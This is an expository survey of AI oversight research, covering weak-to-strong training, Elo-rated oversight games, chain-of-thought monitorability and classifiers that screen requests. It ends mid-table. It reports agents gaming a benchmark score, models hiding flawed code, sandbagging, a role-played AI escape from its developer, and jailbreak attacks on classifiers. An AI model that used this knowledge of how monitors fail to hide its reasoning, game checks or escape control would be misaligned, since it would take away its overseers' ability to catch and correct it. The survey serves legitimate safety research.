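*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) made this design well known. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The larger model nearly always outperformed the smaller one, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. This effect matters for filtering because developers may one day have to train a powerful safety classifier on labels from people who understand the material less well than the classifier could.

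They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the student would score 80% if it learned from correct labels. A student that scores 70% after learning from the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only as good as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was nearly as strong, and almost nothing when it was very weak. On the third task, predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% and rarely more than 20%, even when the gap was small. This task is the closest of the three to safety filtering, because both involve judging a model's answers.

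Burns and colleagues raised recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap between teacher and student by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. But none of their methods worked on every task.

Later researchers have tried to explain why a student can outdo its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several proposals: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training discourages it from fitting every label, or its training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. These are features of a particular student and training run, so a developer can't assume they will hold for a much larger model. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust, notes that earlier students still fell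 short of models trained on correct labels. It also warns that confidently wrong labels do far more damage when conditions differ from those in training.

The highest score so far came from AI agents working as researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on the chatbot-preference problem, using a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

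This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The agents could submit unlimited solutions for scoring, and they found ways to game the score that none of the researchers had predicted. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding problems, so gaming doesn't explain all of the result. Another of their leading methods had done very well on small models, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, and they had tried only one simple way of asking it.

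### Rating overseers like chess players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied overseers that judge a stronger model without training it. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard that tries to catch misbehavior and a Houdini that tries to get away with it. Every model played both roles against every other model.

They rated the players with the Elo system, which chess organizations use to predict results from past games. If the overseer has rating G and the overseen model has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

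1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or 9.1%.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as the model being overseen. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They plotted the game ratings against general ability to see which role's ratings rose more as models improved.

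The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to plateau twice as its general ability increased. Below some level of ability, the model cannot play at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises linearly until the model plays as well as possible, and further ability doesn't help. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe will always draw, however intelligent they are. All three stages appeared when models wrote programs for a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, though the weakest models did not fit this pattern closely.

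The upper plateau matters most for far more capable models. If the ability to evade a certain monitor plateaued, models past that point would be no better at evading it, and overseers could catch up. If only the overseer's performance plateaued, the stronger models would keep pulling ahead. Engels and colleagues assumed that neither side would plateau in their predictions for larger gaps, so those predictions don't settle which is more likely.

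### Four oversight games

In Mafia, one player secretly works against five others, who try to identify that player through discussion and votes. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a third model judges which answer is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a computer program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides who won.

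The table shows how skill in each role changed with general ability. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's skill | Overseen model's skill | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly constant | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
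| Wargames | Rises | Roughly constant | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate in Debate is much higher than in the other games but barely better than guessing, since a judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a random overseer would almost never win.

Added capability helped the overseer more than it helped the opponent in every game except Backdoor Code. This is encouraging for a developer who can keep improving the overseer, but a weak overseer can still fail, because success depends on each side's starting level as well as on how fast it improves. In Wargames, for example, a weak overseer's estimated success rate was the lowest of the four games, although stronger models were hardly better at escaping than weaker ones.

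The steep rise in Backdoor Code came from better programming, and the models showed no sign of becoming better at concealment. To win, the overseen model had to produce a flaw that worked and that the overseer missed. Stronger models more often produced a working flaw, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice.

The 400-point estimates are also extrapolations. The models tested ranged from 1,103 points, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, to 1,377, for the version of ChatGPT available in early 2025. No two were more than 274 points apart, so Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines to reach 400. In an online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they add that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although the paper shows Debate levelling off near 50%.

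The games are simple compared with real oversight. People would find many of the hidden flaws obvious, and the Wargames players only described what they would do. A model that can invent a plausible escape in a story might be unable to carry it out, and the narrator may be wrong about what would work. The percentages are best read as showing that the same capability gap can be harmless in one task and decisive in another, not as estimates of how often a real monitor would fail.

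### Chains of overseers

Developers could try to divide a large capability gap into smaller ones by having each trusted model oversee the next, as in the proposals to extend protection one generation at a time. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and worked out when it helps. The estimates in the table above already assume the best number of steps for each game.

Let g be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let d be the final model's lead over that overseer in the game itself. Suppose that one extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If two models have equal general ability, the one being overseen then leads by d − g. When the developer divides the gap into n equal steps, the overseen model at each step also has a general advantage of g/n, so it leads by

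d − g + g/n.

Every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the chance for one step multiplied by itself n times:

p(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n).

The table below applies this to a general gap of 400 points in two games. The final model leads the first overseer by 400 points in one game and has no lead in the other, because that game favors overseers.

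| Steps | Lead of 400: each step | Lead of 400: whole chain | No lead: each step | No lead: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Smaller steps are easier in both games, but each added step is another chance to fail. With a lead of 400, an overseer would win only half the time against a model of equal general ability. Even the smallest step can't beat those odds, so adding steps only multiplies together more chances of 50% or less. With no lead, an overseer would be 400 points ahead of an equally able model and would beat it 91% of the time. A single large step loses that advantage, and two smaller steps recover part of it. By the fourth step, the extra chances to fail have cancelled most of the gain.

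The formula also gives the best number of steps when the game strongly favors the overseer. Each step then has a small chance of failure, roughly q = 10^((d − g + g/n)/400), and the chain fails with a probability of about nq. This probability is lowest when n = g × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of general ability. That is 2.3 steps for a 400-point gap and 8.6 for a 1,500-point gap.

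Adding steps can't make up for a game that doesn't favor the overseer enough. To bring the chance of failure across a 400-point gap down to 1%, an overseer would need a lead of about 1,100 points over an equally able model, enough to beat it 99.8% of the time. None of the four games gave the overseer a lead close to that. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators hold aircraft to a far stricter standard than a 1% chance of failure, requiring less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. A developer may also have to repeat the process. If each repetition independently had a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding one would fall to half after about 69 repetitions.

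Burns and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they trained a series of students, each on labels from the one before. Adding two intermediate models helped a lot on chess, where recovery was much better when the gap between teacher and student was small. It helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on chatbot preferences, where smaller gaps had not improved recovery. A developer can check in advance whether intermediate models would help by measuring how much easier oversight gets as the gap shrinks.

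Two assumptions make the formula optimistic. The first is that a model can be trusted once its overseer has won, but catching a model misbehaving once doesn't make that model a reliable overseer. The second is that the steps are independent, but a misaligned model that one overseer wrongly approved would go on to judge the next model.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see

The overseen models in those games were trying to win, but oversight can also get harder when the stronger model is merely mistaken. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models attempt more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers.

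Most checkers were good at recognizing correct solutions, but errors became harder to catch as the solver improved. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the difference. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

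A better overseer helped on problems of medium difficulty. It made little difference on hard ones, and accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Improving the overseer may therefore be least useful on hard problems, where people need the most help.

A lower catch rate doesn't always mean more danger, because a stronger model may also make fewer errors. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a weak solver is wrong 40% of the time and a checker misses 32% of its errors, so 12.8% of all its answers are undetected errors. If a stronger solver is wrong only 10% of the time and the checker misses 83% of its errors, undetected errors fall to 8.3% of answers. But a model trying to cause harm, or a user trying to misuse it, has no reason to try less often as the model improves, so in those cases only the catch rate matters.

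*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more hopeful, suggesting that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check, but it is weak evidence for oversight. It tested three models on their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems and found that they judged steps correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. A checker that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the solver had been, so the models only had to do better than that to get this result.

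Debate may help when the checker is much weaker. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge decided whether solutions to programming problems were correct. It was given either a single advocate's argument or that plus a critic's argument against the solution. Adding the critic raised a smaller judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions, by 0.140, and a larger judge's from the same family by 0.033. The larger judge scored much higher than the smaller one with only the advocate but no higher with the critic added, so debate made up for most of the difference between the judges.

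### A simple error that capable monitors missed

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) reports a failure that seems to have little to do with the overseer's capability, although the experiments so far might suggest that a developer needs only a more capable overseer. In the test, an AI assistant served many customers and might reveal one customer's data to another. A monitor read a single exchange and decided whether the information belonged to the person who asked for it.

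Some of these leaks are impossible to detect. If the assistant gives a customer somebody else's delivery address, the exchange looks exactly as it would if the address were right. Others are obvious, as when it gives a blood type as the delivery address. Xu measured this with the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 when leaks and harmless exchanges look identical and 1 when they never look alike. For any monitor that reads one exchange,

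balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of harmless exchanges it approves. At a distance of 0, even a superintelligent monitor could do no better than guess. A perfect score is possible at a distance of 1, and a simple 20-line program achieved it.

Nine language models averaged only 60.9% on these obvious leaks, and the best reached 70%. They ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Xu found no relation between their general capability and their scores. But with nine models, the experiment could have detected only a very strong relation, so it could have missed a moderate one. None of the nine is among the strongest models of late 2026.

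Xu then added one sentence asking the monitor whether the value was of the right kind for the information requested. The average score for the seven models in this test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The added sentence made no difference to the undetectable leaks, and mathematically it could not have. Most of the monitors' failure on obvious leaks therefore came from not being told what to check. Xu could not explain the remaining 16 points, and capability might still matter there.

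This helps developers who can name the error they are worried about, because they may be able to fix a monitor far more cheaply than they could build a stronger one. It helps less with errors that nobody has thought of.

The monitor needed more information to catch the leaks that looked like harmless exchanges. When Xu reran the request with only the other customer's data changed and told the monitor to compare the two answers, accuracy reached 90.0%. When the monitor had to imagine the second run, it scored 50.4%, no better than guessing. The same limit would apply to any overseer, however small the capability gap. It may also apply to overseeing a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, since the overseer would have to compare the model's behavior inside and outside the test, but Xu did not test that case.

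Xu's project also produced an unplanned example of failed AI oversight. Two leading models had judged all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of the test to be sound. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could often guess correctly without understanding the exchange. Correcting this flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

An accurate warning protects only someone who can act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated the sale of a used car with a fault that only the seller knew about. A small monitor that could read the seller's reasoning warned the buyer when the seller was hiding something. Buyers walked away more often after warnings, but weaker buyers often still accepted bad deals. Counting only the monitor's correct alerts would have missed this.

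### How well a weak model stands in for a person

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* directly tests the assumption that everything above depends on, that weak models fail in roughly the way people would.

In that 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.5 argued before judges who were either people without expertise in the subject or weaker AI models. Debate led the people, but not the weaker models, to correct their judgments. The capability gap was largest for the people and the open-source models, so its size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

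If this holds more widely, experiments with AI judges understate how much debate would help people. It also seems to conflict with the finding that debate helped weak judges of programming solutions. The two studies used different tasks and judges, and neither result is enough to predict how well a person would oversee a far more capable system.

Other differences make the experiments too optimistic. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human writing. A student with that skill might learn to reproduce its human teachers' mistakes. The strong students in their experiments were surprisingly bad at copying their weak teachers' mistakes, and larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. This may partly explain why the students outdid their teachers, and it may not hold when the teachers are people.

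The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had also been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out an ability that the text had already demonstrated. Abilities beyond those of any person may be harder to bring out, because no such text exists for them. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this with image models pretrained without labels, and the student still clearly outperformed its teacher. But the task was recognizing objects in pictures, which people do easily. They also suggested having third-grade children supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those with weak AI teachers.

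The overseen models' motives are also artificial. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive because they couldn't retrain the companies' models to do it. A model that had its own reasons to evade oversight might prepare over a long period, or behave well until it mattered. In Debate, they also assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other. Two advanced models might instead cooperate to mislead the judge, and games between debaters who do oppose each other can't show how often that would happen.

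Researchers can score an overseer only on questions whose answers they know, which excludes dangers that no person can recognize. They also have little experience with these methods outside the laboratory. Developers run monitors on their AI agents, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported in October that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using in production the kind of oversight protocols studied in these experiments.

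## Experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning

A weaker monitor can oversee a model more easily when the model writes out how it reached a decision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitors reading the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers. This advantage will carry over to stronger models only if they still have to write their reasoning down and monitors can still understand it. The experiments suggest that models continue to need written reasoning for tasks that are hard for them, but the same tasks may be easy for later models.

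### Written reasoning as working memory

Nearly all of today's strongest models are transformers. To produce each token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't move back down the stack, so if the model needs a result from the top for further reasoning, it has to write that result as text and read it back in at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of steps that depend on earlier ones must pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. Similarly, a person can multiply 7 by 8 in their head but needs paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers.

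The text could still be unreadable if the model used words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn to write from human text and so tend to use words as people do. Developers also usually reward reasoning models for their final answers, not their reasoning, so training puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless.

The argument is about the necessity of written reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues distinguish from a model's propensity to use it. A model will fail a task that requires written reasoning if it stops writing, but a stronger model could lose a mere tendency to think in writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments by Scott Emmons and colleagues as evidence that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

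If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, some of that reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part might not. Korbak and colleagues expect that sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would take a lot of planning. Other harmful actions may take very little, especially once people routinely trust models with high-stakes work.

### How much a model can do without writing

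Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah at Google DeepMind made the argument more precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest series of basic operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. Operations that can run at the same time add little depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only 10, because each round of adding in pairs halves how many numbers are left.

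Depth therefore grows more slowly than model size. The researchers calculated an upper bound on depth of 4,490 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662, or 2.6 times as much, for the one with 27 billion.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

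L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is about 4,920. Doubling d adds only 240 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers adds 4,920. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years, and that none of those that reason in text has a depth above 17,000.

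A new architecture could change this quickly. Some experimental models use latent reasoning, feeding their internal states back into themselves without turning them into words. If the model in the example did this for 1,000 steps, its depth would be about 4.9 million. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token, would usually gain much less depth, but Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling the depth by looping would equal years of growth in standard models.

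Depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but it doesn't measure how much the model actually does, and a model can learn to fit more reasoning into the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues also count ordinary reasoning tokens as readable even if training has garbled them, because they wanted a measure that developers could calculate before training.

Training could make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues worry that very large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, will make its reasoning less like ordinary language. Rewarding reasoning that looks good might make it a less accurate record of how the model decided. Rewarding final answers might have a similar effect, because the same parameters often produce both the answers and the reasoning.

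### How OpenAI scored monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI published "Monitoring Monitorability", a study that used 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. It defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something of interest about a model's behavior.

In an intervention test, the researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In a process test, they choose a problem with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with one of a few theorems, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, they ask the monitor to predict something they can check independently, such as whether a model cheated on a programming task.

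The score, g-mean², is the product of two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The score multiplies the monitor's true positive rate, or recall, which is the share of cheating cases it flags, by its true negative rate, which is the share of innocent cases it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 cases. A monitor that flags 80 of those 100 and clears 810 of the other 900 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything is right 90% of the time but scores 0 × 1 = 0. One that flags half the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 0.25 is a better benchmark for guessing than zero.

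Scores on intervention tests need adjusting because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. If it gives that answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the hint accounts for at least 40 of every 60 hinted answers, or two-thirds. The test shouldn't penalize the monitor for failing to find the hint's influence in the remaining third.

A model can score well on monitorability without writing down everything it does. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a follow-up to the December study, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that multiplies large numbers without mentioning that 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. The researchers therefore measure monitorability instead of faithfulness (how accurately the written reasoning reflects the model's internal computation).

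### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, though scores on one test of reasoning about sycophancy were very low. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In preliminary experiments, the researchers asked models follow-up questions about what they had done. This helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning behind the replies than when they saw only the replies.

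OpenAI tracked monitorability over two reinforcement learning runs of its leading models. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability, but said that much larger runs might.

One test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, did appear to show a decline late in training. Guan and colleagues later traced the decline to a statistical mistake. They had sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and kept the problems where the behavior was more common with it. Even if an intervention has no effect, chance makes the behavior look more common on about half the problems, so the test included problems where there was no influence for the monitor to detect.

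Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60% of the samples to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score. The correction removed the evidence of a decline, but from about step 600 onward, too few problems remained for that test to give a reliable score.

Model size raised more concern. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained models with amounts of pretraining computation that spanned a 100-fold range, gave them reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

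Making this switch requires more computation when the model is used and may slightly reduce ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The switch only helps with tasks the smaller model can do, which may exclude the ones for which people most want a far more capable model. The evidence is also limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend.

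OpenAI also varied how much computation the monitor used. Among monitors of GPT-5 Thinking, larger ones generally did better, and so did those that reasoned for longer. In another experiment, where the monitored model was o4-mini, extra reasoning helped the monitor more when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. A weaker monitor that can read the chain of thought might therefore make up for part of a capability gap by using more computation.

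These results come from artificial tests, which models may recognize. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) describes a less favorable trend that other researchers found with MonitorBench, a set of tests they developed. More capable models tended to be harder to monitor, though they were easier to monitor when the deciding factors shaped their intermediate reasoning and not just their final answers.

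### Whether models can reshape their reasoning on purpose

A model that needs written reasoning might still make it misleading. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* examined controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought when instructed to. Researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by adding simple instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, to problems from existing benchmarks. They measured how often 13 reasoning models complied.

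The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They had usually understood the instruction, and some noted in their reasoning that they were failing to follow it but continued to fail. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. Automatically optimized prompts raised compliance on the instructions used to develop them but helped little with new kinds of instruction.

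Controllability rose with size in two families of open-weight models, but the increase tapered off among the larger models. It fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more training after pretraining. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk" to monitoring, but it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low in more capable models. It therefore decided to publish the scores with future models as an early warning, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

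A model's ability to follow a user's style instructions is only a rough proxy for its ability to hide a motive, since it might be poor at one and better at the other. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of instruction and the monitoring test. A low controllability score is therefore reassuring about one way monitoring could fail, but it can't replace a direct test of monitorability.

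### Why larger models seem to rely on their reasoning both less and more

If a model would give the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote, a monitor might learn little from that reasoning about how the model decided. In an early and discouraging study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with and without written reasoning. On seven of eight question sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's.

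The larger model could often answer without writing out its reasoning first. On one set of easy science questions, it was right 96% of the time with or without written reasoning. On a set of algebra problems, written reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. In a separate experiment on addition, where the researchers controlled the difficulty, models relied less on written reasoning when they were larger and when the sums were easier.

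Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three other model families. Larger Llama 2 models also relied less on their reasoning. But the measure was flawed because a weak model that nearly always picks answer A will give the same answer with or without reasoning. After the researchers corrected for this kind of bias, the measure closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74), so they doubted that it measured faithfulness.

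In a later experiment, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) planted an error in one step of a model's reasoning, removed everything after it and made the model continue. The test used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the error led to a wrong answer 4% of the time on school mathematics (where its normal accuracy was 87%), 22% on general knowledge (75%) and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks (58%). The model therefore depended most on its written steps where it found the questions hardest.

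Xin's study, published in October 2026, used a task in which every correct intermediate step is known. Four boxes contain the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through a series of swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a false one and checked whether the model continued from it. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, did so 97% to 100% of the time.

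Small models may fail to follow an edit because they can't track the boxes. Xin therefore separately analyzed the problems on which a model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Among the 12 models that were reasonably good at the task, larger ones still relied more on what they had written (rank correlation of 0.80).

The task also showed when models needed to write out their reasoning. There are 24 possible arrangements, so guessing is right about 4.2% of the time. When models had to answer immediately, none of the capable ones did noticeably better than chance on average with four or more swaps. With only two swaps, accuracy rose from 9% in the smallest of the standard Qwen3 models to 58% in the largest.

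This explains most of the apparent conflict with the 2023 results. When a task needs more steps than a model can do internally, a more capable model makes better use of its written steps and depends on them more. Once a model can do the whole task internally, it no longer needs to write out the steps. Reliance on written reasoning for a given task could therefore rise and then fall as models grow.

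Suppose today's model can reliably track two swaps without writing anything down, and its successor can track four. Monitoring the successor would work as before on 24-swap problems, but on four-swap problems it would work only if the model still wrote down its reasoning when it didn't need to. The same could happen with a dangerous task of fixed difficulty. Monitoring results on the hardest tasks a new model can do might look just as good as before, even though the model no longer needed to write anything to do the dangerous one.

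Xin tested only one artificial task and models of up to 14 billion parameters, with the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning mode switched off. The largest models already followed nearly every edit, so the experiment couldn't show at what size models might start to rely less on their written steps. Xin suggests tracking how well models answer without any written steps, because that should improve before their reliance falls.

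Even reasoning that a model really uses may be too difficult for a monitor to judge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a panel of three AI judges to assess models' analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Across three models, they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Monitors could have the same difficulty with a far more capable model, even if it wrote down every important step.

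### What the studies predicted for the next models

No study published before September 2026 forecast a monitorability score for the next generation of models. The firmest prediction was that if developers kept to standard transformers that reason in text, their models would still have to write something down for tasks requiring enough steps that each depend on the one before. This follows from the architecture, but nobody had shown which dangerous tasks require that many steps, or that a monitor would understand the text.

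OpenAI's measurements from two training runs supported a weaker expectation, that reinforcement learning on a similar scale would leave monitorability roughly unchanged. Its experiment on model size, however, suggested that a larger model would be harder to monitor than a smaller one of equal ability that reasoned for longer.

The controllability results did not give a clear forecast either. A successor would probably be larger, which tended to raise controllability, but it might also undergo more reinforcement learning and reason for longer, which tended to lower it. OpenAI had not measured the combined effect. If developers trained the successor to reach its answers with less writing, they could no longer rely on longer reasoning to lower controllability.

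In the summer of 2026, developers therefore had some reason to expect monitoring to work about as well on their next model, but little basis for confidence if its size, training or architecture changed a lot. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, and Sheffield and colleagues note that it was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors. Their measurements and Xin's results came too late to serve as forecasts for that model.

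## Test records of classifiers that screen requests and answers

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to misuse than its predecessor, although it was also harder to monitor. Protection against misuse by people has improved over several generations of models, mostly because developers kept working on it. This is fairly good evidence that developers can rebuild input-output classifiers for each new model, but weaker evidence that today's classifiers would protect a far more capable one.

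### Building a classifier from written rules

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's main addition was a pair of classifiers based on a constitution, a plain-English list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) listed acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production as harmful, and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

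A language model without safety training then writes many harmful and harmless requests and answers. The developers translate and paraphrase these, add known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers to tell harmful from harmless. If a new danger appears, they can add it to the constitution and generate more examples. Unlike data filtering, this doesn't require retraining the protected model.

In the first system, one classifier read the request and a second read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading before the whole answer had been checked.

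Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions on a dangerous subject. Anthropic estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

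The early version refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. In automated tests, a later, more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not trained on, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

### Reading the protected model's internal activity

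Running a second language model on every exchange is expensive. The successor system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 therefore starts with a probe. At each token, the probe takes the internal numbers a₁, a₂ and so on that the protected model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

A high z means the exchange looks harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, computing z takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

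One odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers averaged scores over 16 tokens during training. They also had only one label for each whole exchange, although a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Their training method gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score without penalty.

When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also screens the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. On recorded attacks, a probe and a classifier together did better than either alone or two classifiers together, probably because a probe and a classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do.

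Anthropic tested a classifier that adds only about as much computation as one more layer of the model it protects. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that adds about 25% to computation. Anthropic cautioned that people still needed to attack the new classifier directly, because some of the test attacks came from people trying to beat other classifiers.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious success is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

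| System | Protected model | Computing cost relative to the first system | Serious successes per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
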